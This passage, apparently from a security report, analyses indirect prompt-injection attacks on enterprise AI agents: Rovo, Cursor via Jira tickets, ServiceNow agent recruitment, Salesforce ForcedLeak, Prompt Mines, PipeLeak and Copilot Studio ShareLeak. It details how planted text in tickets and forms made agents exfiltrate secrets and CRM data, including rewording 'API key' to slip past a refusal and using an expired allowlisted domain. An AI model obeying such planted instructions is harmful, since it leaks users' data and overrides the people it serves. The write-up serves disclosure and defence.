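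But Rovo may be less likely to follow instructions in a ticket than in a file. In PromptArmor's example, the user gave Rovo a document that appeared to explain how to do the task, so the model had some reason to follow it. A planted ticket would be one search result among many, and Rovo might not retrieve it at all. Rovo would retrieve it if an employee asked about the ticket, which is an everyday request in a helpdesk. An outsider's ticket could therefore probably carry the attack, but PromptArmor hasn't shown that it does.

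If it does, the attack would be easier than Cato's version. The data leaves through a web request, so the attacker doesn't need to see the ticket again or receive a reply, and blocking replies to customers wouldn't stop it. Any intake channel that puts a stranger's text in Jira would be enough, including an email from an address the attacker never checks.

Four months before this disclosure, Colon (2026) answered "No" to the question in the title of *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*. Colon is a volunteer "community champion" on Atlassian's forum, not an employee. Colon argued that Rovo treats file contents as data, not commands, that user content cannot override the system's instructions, and that Rovo never shows users anything they lack permission to see. PromptArmor's result contradicts the first two claims. The third may well be true, but it doesn't protect against this attack,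 which takes only data the user is allowed to see.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up on 4 June and 29 July, and published its findings after hearing nothing more. As of 8 August, The Hacker News had found no update and could not confirm whether Atlassian had fixed the problem since publication. Nobody else had reproduced the finding about the web search setting by that date. Rovo is on by default for customers on Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, although administrators can block it for particular products.

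Press coverage that week also described RovoBlast, a different flaw in the same assistant. Varonis, a data security company, found that a specially made link could load an attacker's instructions into Rovo's chat when a logged-in user clicked it. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July, before Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* and other reports appeared. RovoBlast requires a click rather than a ticket, so the fix doesn't show that Atlassian has closed the route PromptArmor found.

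### From a Zendesk address to a programmer's editor

In Cato's demonstration, the ticket stayed in the product where the outsider filed it. But many companies copy tickets between systems, so a stranger's text can also reach employees who never deal with customers. In a typical case, a customer emails a bug report to the support address, Zendesk turns it into a ticket, and an automatic connection copies the ticket into Jira for the programmers.

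Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, tested how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, handled a malicious ticket already in Jira. Programmers can connect Cursor to Jira through an MCP server and ask it to work on the tickets assigned to them. The agent can then read the ticket and the company's source code, and make web requests. The researcher described how an email to a Zendesk address could become a Jira ticket, but did not report sending one. This gap is small because connections between Zendesk and Jira are meant to copy tickets, but the copying could shorten or reformat the text.

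The first ticket asked fairly openly for API keys, which are secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to other services. Cursor refused, and its displayed reasoning included a note that it should not search for and expose sensitive data. The researcher then rewrote the ticket, replacing the term "API key" with the name of a fruit. This time Cursor searched the code, found a token that works much like a password, and sent it out.

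The model refused the ticket that named the secrets but complied with the one that described them indirectly, evidently because it did not recognise the second as a request for the same secrets. A filter that searches incoming tickets for phrases such as "API key" would also miss the indirect request.

A second test targeted a file outside the project, where programmers commonly store credentials for Amazon's cloud service. The researcher used dummy credentials. Cursor rejected several attempts on security grounds before one worked. The successful ticket was a request for help with a technical fault and contained encoded instructions. The decoded instructions gave the credentials a harmless made-up name and described the file and its contents by their features. They then directed the agent to look up the supposed fault at a web address that included what it had found. Cursor's External-File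 Protection setting was on but didn't prevent the agent from reading the file.

Zenity gives no success rate for either test, but its account of the refusals shows that the attack took several tries and that the model resisted the more obvious ones. Cato's article gives no such detail. The researcher could see each refusal and the reasons for it. Someone emailing a support address couldn't see these, but could practise beforehand on their own copy of Cursor.

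#### Automatic approval

Cursor normally requires the user's approval before the agent uses a tool, except in auto-run mode. Zenity calls auto-run a common choice because "approving every tool call is exhausting". In the first test, auto-run let the agent read the ticket and send the token without stopping for approval.

The account of the second test is less clear. The researcher first says auto-run was on, then explains that he had turned it off as a precaution when the agent was about to send the credentials. He concludes that with auto-run on, the agent would have sent them automatically. This is very likely, since the agent had already prepared the request, but the test demonstrated every step except sending the credentials.

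The programmer would have had a real chance to stop the theft when asked for approval, but could still have missed it. The planted instructions sent the agent to a website whose name suggested debugging information, which is normal to consult while fixing a fault. To spot the problem, the programmer would have had to read the whole address and recognise the credentials at the end.

Zenity also suggests that the agent could leak the secret without using a suspicious website, by writing it in a comment on the Jira ticket. If the company's connection also copies comments from Jira back to Zendesk, the secret could return to the system where the outsider's request began. The outsider would see it if the copied comment became a public reply, but not if it became an internal note. Zenity didn't test this.

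#### Cursor's reply

Zenity reported its findings to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Cursor replied three days later, calling the problem "a known issue" and agreeing that MCP servers connected to untrusted data "present a serious risk to users". It advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content. It also recommended using a .cursorignore file to list files that the agent should not access.

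Cursor's advice about trusted content is difficult to follow with Jira. A programmer who reviewed Atlassian's server would find a genuine product from a well-known company, connected to the team's own tickets, but would not learn that a colleague in customer support had set up a connection from Zendesk. To follow the advice properly, a company would have to trace where the tickets come from, and Zenity recommends this kind of inventory. Cursor suggested .cursorignore for secrets stored in a project, but the cloud credentials in the second test were outside the project. Zenity considers the file worth using but not a guaranteed safeguard.

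### ServiceNow and the agent that found a colleague

One response to all of these attacks is to give the agent that reads tickets very few tools. If it can only read and summarise, planted instructions can't make it change a record or send an email. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed how this precaution can fail in ServiceNow when agents can call on one another.

ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, includes a feature called agent discovery. If an agent can't complete a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches for a more suitable agent, and another component passes the work to it. Customers therefore don't have to plan every combination of agents in advance.

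Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of SaaS security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads, summarises and categorises IT incident tickets. The other can read, create and update many kinds of records. Costello then created a low-privilege user account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's.

From this account he filed a ticket with instructions in the description field for any agent reading it to fetch the description of a particular other ticket and copy it into this one before doing its normal work. The instructions also allowed the agent to look for other agents to help if it couldn't do this itself. According to AppOmni, when the administrator used the first agent on the ticket, it enlisted the record-management agent, which read the other ticket and copied the text across. The person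 who filed the ticket could then read the confidential text in it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on the whole time.

In other tests, more elaborate instructions led agents to give the attacker's account the administrator role or, if outgoing mail was set up, to email the contents of records. AppOmni calls the attack "second-order prompt injection". It is a form of indirect prompt injection, new in that one agent recruits another.

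#### The default settings

AppOmni identifies three settings that must all be on for one agent to recruit another, and all three are on by default. Two other settings affect how much damage the recruited agent can do.

| Setting | Default | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | ServiceNow's own model, which supports agent discovery (so does the Azure OpenAI alternative) | Agents can search for one another |
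| Team | Agents in the same chat channel join the same team | The ticket reader can reach the stronger agent |
| Discoverability | On for every agent that a customer publishes | The search can find the stronger agent |
| Permissions | Those of the user who starts the conversation | Both agents have the administrator's access |
| Override that makes an agent use all its tools without approval | Off | If someone turns it on, tools set to ask for approval can stop asking |

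The team setting is probably the easiest to overlook. An administrator who adds two agents to a channel is likely to think about which people can use it, and Costello's channel was properly limited to administrators. But the default grouping also let the agents reach each other, and let an ordinary user reach both indirectly through the ticket.

AppOmni reports that the attack works only when the agents' tools run without asking for approval. It therefore mainly recommends that any tool that can change records or send email run in supervised mode, in which the user reviews each action. It also advises dividing agents into teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't reach one that edits records. The first agent can still follow planted instructions, but separate teams limit what it can do. AppOmni also recommends its own product for monitoring agents, but supervised mode and separate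 teams are settings that ServiceNow customers already have.

#### ServiceNow's response and the unrelated flaw

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Because there is no bug to patch for all customers at once, each one has to find and change the relevant settings.

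AppOmni also found CVE-2025-12420, an authentication flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform that could let someone without a login impersonate a legitimate user. It had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and could be exploited without an agent reading a planted ticket. ServiceNow patched most of its hosted systems on 30 October 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* covers both findings, which makes them easy to confuse. The patch doesn't separate a customer's agents into teams or put their tools in supervised mode.

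#### An insider's ticket or an outsider's

In AppOmni's test, unlike Cato's, the attacker who planted the instructions had an account on the company's ServiceNow system. AppOmni did not test a ticket from someone without an account. An employee or contractor with few privileges might use the attack to read confidential tickets or gain administrator rights, but the company can at least identify and discipline them.

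The mechanism may not depend on the account, though. Costello warns that the risk applies to any agent that reads a field filled in by someone other than the user who invoked the agent. A stranger can fill in such a field by email if the company has set ServiceNow to accept unknown senders. If an administrator or support manager then asked an agent about the case, and a stronger agent was available in the same team, the planted instructions might work in the same way.

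Costello's low-privilege user could open the ticket and read the copied text. An attacker who had only sent an email would find it harder to get the data out, because they might have no access to the ticket. They would need a portal account, a reply that included the copied text, or an agent able to send email. AppOmni's tests show that sending the data by email can work when a company has enabled outgoing mail for the agent.

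## ForcedLeak, the Salesforce lead form and the expired domain

A support portal may require an account, but a company's "contact sales" form is usually open to anyone. On 25 September 2025 Noma Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed an attack it called ForcedLeak, which used such a form to send sales leads' email addresses to the attacker's server. The researchers enabled Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature themselves for the test. Their report, copied to an online forum in *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), names no outside victim.

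### From a question about colours to a list of addresses

Noma first checked whether Agentforce would answer questions unrelated to its work. The researchers asked what colour red and yellow make, and the agent replied "Orange". They took this as a sign of "insufficient context boundaries" that an attacker could exploit. The reply is weak evidence of a security flaw, because prompt injection depends on who wrote a request rather than on its subject. The attack could still have worked on an agent that answered only sales questions, since a question about leads' email addresses is a sales question.

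The researchers then looked for a form field with enough room and chose Description. They list its limit as 42,000 characters, compared with 80 each for last name and email and 40 each for first name and company. The text they planted there was about 400 characters long, so a limit of 1,000, which is plenty for most enquiries, would not have stopped it. A limit of 200 would have blocked this particular text, but also many legitimate enquiries.

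The planted text was a numbered list of four requests. The first was for the number of leads, the second repeated the question about colours, the third was for the leads' email addresses, and the fourth was for a picture at the end of the reply, with the email addresses in the picture's web address. The colour question was probably a marker for the researchers. If "orange" turned up in an answer about a sales lead, the agent had almost certainly taken it from the form.

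The text then sat in the CRM until an employee asked about the lead. Noma also wrote that request, naming the lead and telling the agent to answer the lead's questions and draft an email to the lead with the results. The agent fetched the record and followed the planted requests as well as the employee's. It searched the CRM for the leads' addresses and wrote the code for the picture into its output.

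The list of email addresses was at the end of the picture's web address, where websites normally put details such as the picture's size. Noma had rented a server from Amazon and set it to log every request, so it recorded the email addresses as soon as the browser requested the picture. The server didn't need a picture to send back. The employee didn't have to click anything, and the planted text captioned the picture as a customer's logo.

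None of the individual techniques was new. Zenity compares ForcedLeak with its own *Prompt Mines* attack, published a month earlier, which also used Salesforce's intake channels to plant text for an assistant to find later. *Prompt Mines* corrupted records, whereas ForcedLeak extracted data. Itay Ravia, head of the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, an attack Aim Labs had already disclosed in a Microsoft product. Noma's contribution was to combine a public form with a working way to get data out of one of the most widely used CRMs.

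### Content Security Policy and the $5 domain

Salesforce had a defence against pictures of this kind, called a Content Security Policy. This is a list of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page, specifying where the browser may load each type of content from, such as scripts, pictures and fonts. A bank, for example, might allow pictures only from its own domain and from the company that hosts its photographs. If somebody inserted a picture from any other domain, the browser would not request it, so no data could leave in the request.

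Web developers use these policies mostly to limit the damage from cross-site scripting. They also suit AI agents, because the browser enforces them whatever the model writes. The NCSC article recommends this kind of fixed limit outside the model.

But the rules identify a site by its domain name, and domain names are rented. If the holder stops paying, somebody else can register the name, and any policy that still lists it will then allow content from the new owner. Salesforce's policy allowed pictures from 22 domains or groups of domains. Twelve had "slack" in the name (Salesforce owns the messaging company Slack), including several apparently meant for government or military use. Another was my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

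The employee's browser then followed the policy correctly and sent the addresses to Noma. Anyone glancing through a log of web traffic would take the domain for Salesforce's own, and SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says this gave the attack a significant chance of going unnoticed.

Salesforce could have found the problem with a routine check of who owned each domain on its allowlist and when the registration expired. Such a check has little to do with AI, but the lapse did more damage than it once would have because an agent that reads strangers' messages and writes HTML image tags makes a bad allowlist entry much easier for outsiders to exploit.

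### Whether the lapsed domain was the only way out

Noma writes that without a way around the policy, stealing the data "would have been impossible". This is probably too strong.

The same policy allowed pictures from any address ending in amazonaws.com or cloudinary.com. Amazon gives its cloud customers addresses ending in the first, and Cloudinary hosts pictures for other companies' websites. Anyone with a payment card can open an Amazon cloud account, publish a file and log the requests for it. An attacker could therefore probably have used Amazon to collect the email addresses without buying a domain. This is an inference from the published list. Noma does not report testing it, and another Salesforce restriction might have prevented it.

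Some shared services on the list would not have helped an attacker. For example, Twitter (now X) uses twimg.com for pictures in posts. Anyone can post a picture there, but the poster can't see the web requests for it, which would contain the stolen data. Cloudinary is harder to judge because its usefulness to an attacker depends on how much it shows customers about individual requests.

If the inference about Amazon is right, Salesforce's policy of trusting whole hosting companies was a broader weakness than the lapsed domain, and recovering the domain would not have fixed it. Salesforce may have had good reason to list these companies, since its customers presumably store images with them and want to see those images in the CRM.

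The data could also have leaked without an image, because the employee's request told the agent to draft an email to the lead, who was the attacker. If the agent put its answers in the draft and the employee sent it, the other leads' addresses would have gone out in an ordinary email, which a Content Security Policy doesn't affect. Most employees who read the draft would surely notice a list of strangers' addresses, but some would send it unread, and some agents can send email without anyone reviewing it. Noma didn't report testing this route either.

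### The request to answer the lead's questions

Noma calls the employee's request its "Final Optimized Prompt", so the researchers presumably tried others. The wording matters because telling an agent to answer a lead's questions gives it a reason to act on text in the lead's record, and Noma had phrased most of the planted text as questions. The agent could therefore carry out most of the theft by doing what the employee had asked, without mistaking the stranger for the employee.

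If the employee had only wanted a summary, the agent might have reported that the lead contained a request for other people's email addresses, which would have exposed the attack. Noma gives no success rate for its own wording and no comparison with a neutral request, such as "Tell me about Sofia Rodriguez" from Salesforce's training exercise. A company therefore can't learn from the demonstration how often its employees' everyday questions would trigger the instructions in a planted lead.

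As an invented example, suppose that one request in five asks the agent to answer a lead's questions, and that the agent follows planted instructions in half of those cases but in only 2% of all others. The overall rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116, or about 12%. Requests to answer a lead contribute 0.1 of that 0.116, so they account for 86% of the cases in which the agent follows planted instructions. A company in this position would do well to restrict what the agent can look up while it is answering a lead. That restriction would help much less if the agent followed planted instructions equally often for every kind of request.

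The favourable wording doesn't make the finding unrealistic. Much of the work sales staff do with leads is answering their questions, and a busy rep would readily ask an agent to "answer their questions and draft an email". Salesforce's lead nurturing agent mainly answers prospects' questions, and it does so without an employee wording the request.

The employee's words also didn't cover everything the agent did. The request for a picture wasn't a question, and a rep who asked a new colleague to answer a prospect's questions would be appalled if the colleague sent over the contact details of all the other prospects. The agent didn't distinguish between permission to answer someone and permission to tell them anything they ask. Noma showed this failure convincingly but offers much less support for the broader idea that Agentforce would obey any instruction in any record.

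Alon Tron, Noma's co-founder and chief technology officer, nevertheless described the result in those broader terms. "We were able to compromise the agent and tell it to do whatever," he said (Çelebi, 2025, *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma “ForcedLeak” exploit*). According to Tron, an attacker could also have the agent alter CRM records or delete entire databases. In the published test, the agent looked up leads and wrote a reply. An agent could plausibly alter records if it has tools for that, as many do, but deleting a database would require a tool that a sales agent has no reason to have.

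Noma's description of who was exposed is also an upper limit, because it covers every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled. At some of them, nobody would have used the agent on web leads, or the agent would have had no tool for searching the rest of the database.

### From the report to the fix

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July. On 8 September, 42 days after the report, Salesforce began to enforce a feature called Trusted URLs for Agentforce and its Einstein AI products. Noma published 17 days later. The 8 September entry is missing from Nytro's copy of the timeline, but Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, and Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* both give it.

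Willison writes in *ForcedLeak* that Salesforce first audited and corrected its Content Security Policy, then added the Trusted URLs check on what agents write. Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates all of this to 8 September or earlier, so the attack as Noma described it no longer worked by the time the public heard of it.

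While Salesforce was working on the fix, it also began requiring human confirmation for a number of standard agent actions, to reduce the risk from prompt injection. Its *Security Advisories* date these changes to 14 and 25 August. The actions include updating a customer's contact details, adding a comment to a case, cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce calls the change proactive and doesn't connect it with Noma's report. It wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, which used none of these actions. It is relevant to attacks like Cato's, where the agent posted stolen tickets in a reply, because a comment on a Salesforce case could expose data in the same way.

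Salesforce gave the press a statement, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* prints in full. The company said it had released patches that "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs", and it called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". (Çelebi mistakenly writes that the patches block "trusted" URLs.) Salesforce didn't dispute Noma's account in the statement, or mention whether it had looked for signs that anyone else had used the attack. Hackread discusses ForcedLeak alongside the large thefts of Salesforce customers' data that year, but reports no link between them.

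Nearly every article about ForcedLeak repeats its severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The score uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a number from answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much secret data the flaw exposes. According to Çelebi, Noma assigned the 9.4 itself, and Hackread adds that the initial rating was 9.1. Noma's report doesn't include the answers used to calculate the score. Noma sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in a high score, though most assessors would give a high score to an attack that needs no login and exposes a customer database. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how often the agent would follow injected instructions.

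The report also has no CVE number, the identifier for a flaw in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, although EchoLeak has one. Websites that collect vulnerability reports sometimes attach the wrong number to a well-known name, so a CVE number for ForcedLeak is unreliable unless Salesforce or the catalogue confirms it.

### How Trusted URLs works

Under the new rule, each customer's administrator keeps an allowlist of outside web addresses. An agent can produce or call an outside address only if the address is on this list or in the agent's own instructions, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Salesforce's standard addresses are allowed from the start. For each new entry, the administrator chooses what the browser may load from it, so a site can be allowed for links but not for pictures.

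PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the software replaces each unlisted address with a placeholder before the agent's reply appears in the Salesforce web app. The browser never receives the picture's address, so it can't request the picture. This covers more than the Content Security Policy did, because the software removes links as well as pictures. Without it, planted instructions could make the agent write a link that, when the employee clicks it, sends out stolen data in the address or opens a fake login page.

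Like the old policy, the new rule has the drawback that somebody has to maintain a list. Salesforce had one list and let a domain on it expire. Now every customer has a list too, often maintained by an administrator with plenty of other work. TechNadu notes that an entry applies to the customer's whole Salesforce system, so an address that someone adds for one agent becomes available elsewhere too.

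PromptArmor advises against trusted URL entries that cover any site where the public can post material, and suggests disallowing pictures from a site unless the company needs them. Yet the sites that companies most want to add often allow public posting. Salesforce's own advice, as Çelebi reports it, gives Google feedback forms as an example of something to list, and Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses Google Docs. An attacker can create a Google form or document as easily as a customer can. The employee would still have to open it, so this is a smaller risk than a picture that loads automatically, but an administrator who lists the whole domain also allows links to pages made by strangers.

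Sorting the possible exits by what Noma demonstrated and what the fix covers gives a more exact picture than the word "patched":

| Exit channel | Did Noma demonstrate it? | Effect of Trusted URLs |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from the lapsed domain | Yes | Closed |
| Picture from a shared host such as Amazon | No, inferred from the policy | Closed unless an administrator lists the host |
| Link that an employee clicks | No | Closed unless an administrator lists the site |
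| Stolen data in the text of an email to the lead | No, inferred from the employee's request | None |
| Stolen data in a comment that the attacker can read | No | None, though Salesforce's August change requires confirmation for case comments |

The last two rows involve no web address, so a check on web addresses can't help. PromptArmor similarly thinks the agent's tools need separate defences, such as human approval. Its description of the placeholder system covers only the chat inside Salesforce's web app, and Salesforce has many other AI features.

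### The form still accepts the text

All of Salesforce's September changes apply after the agent has read the lead and written its reply. A stranger can still put 400 characters of instructions in the Description field, and an agent with an employee's access to the CRM can still read them. Salesforce acknowledged this in an alert quoted by The Hacker News, calling Trusted URLs a "defense-in-depth control" against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Defence in depth means having several layers of protection in case one fails, and Salesforce expects the model to be the layer that fails.

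It was reasonable to block the exit first, because Salesforce could do that for all its customers within weeks and the block works the same way every time. Nobody has an equally dependable fix for the model itself. Tron told Çelebi that Salesforce was also working on "the root cause" and that he expected stronger filtering of prompts. Salesforce has since added a setting that detects prompt injection, but PromptArmor found that it was still in beta and that its terms appear to let Salesforce train AI on the customer's data while the setting is on. Some companies will refuse those terms for their customer database.

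Noma advises Salesforce customers to search their existing leads for suspicious text, check what people submit through forms, and clean data from untrusted sources. Searching old leads is worthwhile because text that arrived before September 2025 is still in the database, and an agent may yet read it. Cleaning is harder. A person would have found Noma's planted text strange, since prospects don't normally ask about colours or for other people's email addresses, but a simple filter can't easily tell such ordinary sentences from a real enquiry. The code for the picture was easier to detect, and a filter that removed code from form entries would have stopped this version of the attack with almost no effect on honest customers. An attacker could respond by describing the picture in plain words and leaving the agent to write the code.

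Because the lead form still lets untrusted text in, the protection depends on the checks on outgoing data having no gaps. Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that Zenity disclosed a gap in the Trusted URLs check a year later. Zenity had reached it through the same lead form, and Salesforce had fixed it in August 2026.

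## Later attacks through lead, case and SharePoint forms

Trusted URLs takes effect after an agent has read a stranger's text. Salesforce had tried to keep the model in Einstein, its CRM's AI assistant, from acting on such text in the first place. The model chose which tool to call, but ordinary software showed the employee the result without the model reading it. Zenity Labs describes this design as a conscious choice of security over usability, and it seemed to make indirect prompt injection nearly impossible.

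Zenity's *Prompt Mines* attack got around this design with four support cases.

### Four cases and a delayed instruction

Zenity's researchers noticed that Einstein could answer follow-up questions about results it had already displayed. The results stayed in the conversation, so the model read them along with the employee's next question. To test this, the researchers filed a case and used its subject line to tell Einstein that the user's name was Tom. They asked Einstein for the open cases, then for the user's name, and it answered "Tom".

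A second planted case contained two invented account names and an instruction for Einstein not to use any tools when someone asked about accounts. Einstein normally answers that question by searching the database, but this time it gave the invented names. The planted case never appeared on screen because Einstein displayed only the first three records it found and kept the others in the conversation.

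Changing the company's records took longer instructions, but the search returned only one free-text field, the subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters. Zenity therefore split the instructions among four cases, for a maximum of 1,020 characters. In one case, Zenity presented the others as a new company policy. In two more, it wrote that "the first case" was about replacing every customer's contact details with an address of the attacker's choosing, and explained which tools to use. In the last, it told Einstein to carry out that case when asked about it, instead of describing it.

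An employee then had to ask two ordinary questions, one about the open cases and one about the subject of the first case. After the second, Einstein overwrote the contact details throughout the CRM. Zenity found that planted text could still take effect five turns after entering the conversation.

This attack can fail in more ways than one that uses a single lead. The same search has to return all four cases, and in a busy helpdesk newer cases could separate them or push some out of the results. If the four are at the top of the list, the employee may see three very odd subject lines. Zenity doesn't report how many cases Einstein retrieved at a time or how often the full chain worked. Still, the attack shows that a length limit on a field is a weak defence when the attacker can submit the form again.

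The attack also needed a tool for changing records, which Einstein lacked by default. In Zenity's scenario, an administrator has added Update Customer Contact, a ready-made action that takes two clicks to install. Many companies would presumably want it, since an assistant that can only look things up saves less work.

Corrupted contact details can also lead to theft later. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration, apparently of the same attack, in which Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury rerouted customer contacts through the attacker's domains. If the new addresses belong to the attacker, the company's staff will send quotes and invoices there until somebody notices.

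Salesforce told Zenity that its engineers already knew about the problem but gave no timeline for a fix. Zenity wrote that the attack still worked when it published. The confirmation requirement that Salesforce introduced in August 2025 covers updates to a customer's contact details, so it should now interrupt this version of the attack. An employee who asked what a case was about and was then asked to confirm a change to a customer's email address would have good reason to refuse. But the requirement covers a list of Salesforce's standard actions, and companies can also give Einstein actions written by their own developers.

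### PipeLeak and the email exit

Noma's ForcedLeak test didn't show whether an agent would put stolen data in an email, which Trusted URLs doesn't prevent. On 15 April 2026, Capsule Security, a start-up that sells monitoring for AI agents, showed that one would, with an attack it called PipeLeak.

An attacker plants instructions in a public lead form that requires no login. When an employee later asks Agentforce to review or process the lead, the agent treats those instructions as part of the task. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes a demonstration by Capsule in which the agent called a function that retrieves lead information and emailed the results to an outside address. It could do this for many leads at once.

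The employee saw no sign that data had left, according to the VentureBeat article *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told the technology outlet that the researchers had found no limit on the amount: "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM."

Paz's remark may overstate what would happen at a large company. A test database is usually small, and an agent working through a million leads would need many tool calls, any of which could fail or attract attention. But the absence of a limit is still a weakness. An agent answering one prospect rarely needs the records of more than a few others. A cap of, say, ten records per request would have greatly slowed the theft of a database, with little inconvenience to honest users.

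A filter on recipients is harder to design. VentureBeat suggests restricting agents' outgoing email to the company's own domains, which suits an agent that only notifies colleagues. But a sales agent has to write to strangers, and an attacker can enter any email address in the lead form. The agent could then send the stolen records to the same address it was supposed to reply to.

#### Salesforce's position on configuration

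Salesforce accepted that the planted instructions had worked. CSO Online reports that the company called the way the data got out "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Salesforce's position implies that customers who let an agent send email without approval have chosen the risk. Atlassian and ServiceNow responded similarly to the attacks on their products.

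Paz objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". That is fair, but defending against PipeLeak doesn't require approving every operation. The company could let the agent read and summarise leads freely and require a person's approval only before an email goes out. Reps often read drafted emails before sending them anyway, so this would add little work. Experiments on human approval address whether reps would read carefully enough to catch a theft.

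Capsule's stronger argument was about defaults. Customers may be responsible for their configuration, but Salesforce sets the defaults, and many administrators will never change them.

Salesforce apparently came to agree. The news site Claw Times reports that on the day of the disclosure, a spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default for agents' email actions. Claw Times attributes the statement to VentureBeat, so the evidence is second-hand. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* also reports that Salesforce had addressed the problem, without saying how. A new default doesn't always alter existing configurations, so administrators have good reason to check the setting in their own system, especially for agents they set up before April 2026.

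Confirmation also requires someone to be present, as in PipeLeak, where an employee has just asked about a lead. It suits Salesforce's lead nurturing agent less well, because that agent emails prospects by itself and would lose most of its value if a rep had to approve each message. Claw Times doesn't report whether the new default applies to such agents.

Capsule has an interest in a dramatic account because it sells a product that inspects each tool call before an agent makes it, and it announced $7 million in funding on the same day as its findings. CSO Online and VentureBeat report neither PipeLeak's success rate nor the exact wording of the employee's request. The basic finding is still easy to believe, because in ForcedLeak an Agentforce agent had already collected leads' addresses on a stranger's instructions, and Capsule only had to send the data out by email instead of through an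 image.

### ShareLeak and the SharePoint form

On the same day, Capsule disclosed a similar attack, which it called ShareLeak, on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Companies can connect these agents to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and structured lists, and have an agent start whenever somebody submits a SharePoint form.

The attacker enters instructions in an ordinary form field, such as the comments field. In Capsule's test, the text imitated a system message, which a company uses to configure its agent. Copilot Studio joined the unfiltered form text to the agent's real configuration, so the model read the two together. The agent then searched the connected SharePoint lists for customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and emailed them to the attacker through Outlook.

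This arrangement helps the attacker in two ways. Submitting the form starts the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee to ask the right question. The attacker's text is also next to the company's instructions, where a model has the fewest cues to tell them apart. In Agentforce, the text of a lead at least arrives as the result of a tool call.

Two protections failed. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but didn't stop it. The company's data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential information leaving the organisation, raised no alarm because the agent had used a permitted Outlook action. The first failure is more troubling because the safety mechanisms had detected a problem before the email was sent.

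Microsoft treated ShareLeak as a flaw in its own product. Capsule found it on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. A week later, Microsoft published an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), as CVE-2026-21520. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker can exploit it without a login or any action by a user. Microsoft made the fix on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install.

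Capsule calls it "highly unusual" for a company to assign a CVE number to prompt injection in a platform for building agents. Salesforce assigned none to PipeLeak. Security teams use these numbers to track which flaws affect them, so they may never list a problem that a vendor classes as configuration.

#### Whether data escaped after the patch

The details in VentureBeat's article don't support the claim that the patch failed, although its headline can be read that way and Claw Times states that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". The data got past Microsoft's safety mechanisms during Capsule's testing, and the article describes no test after 15 January. It also advises companies to look for signs of theft between 24 November and 15 January, which would be strange if the leak had continued. CSO Online likewise describes the ignored warning first and the patch afterwards.

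Microsoft's status fields, reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), list an official fix and no known exploitation. So the data most likely got past a warning before the patch, and Claw Times probably misread the headline. However, none of these accounts mentions anyone repeating the attack after the patch, so their only evidence that it works is Microsoft's statement.

VentureBeat's dates for the search start too late. Capsule discovered the flaw on 24 November, but it must have existed before then. A company that connected an agent to a public form in the summer should search from then on.

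How long the patch will last depends on what Microsoft changed, which neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online explains. If Copilot Studio now keeps form entries separate from the agent's configuration, an attacker would need a different method. If it only blocks text resembling Capsule's, rewording may be enough. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an earlier Zenity attack that extracted data from a Copilot Studio agent. Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft's fix for that attack mainly filtered the known attack text.

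### SalesBleed and the return of the picture

By the spring of 2026, Salesforce had a check on web addresses and, apparently, a confirmation step for email. On 1 June, Zenity told Salesforce that the address check had a flaw. Zenity published the attack on 24 September under the name SalesBleed.

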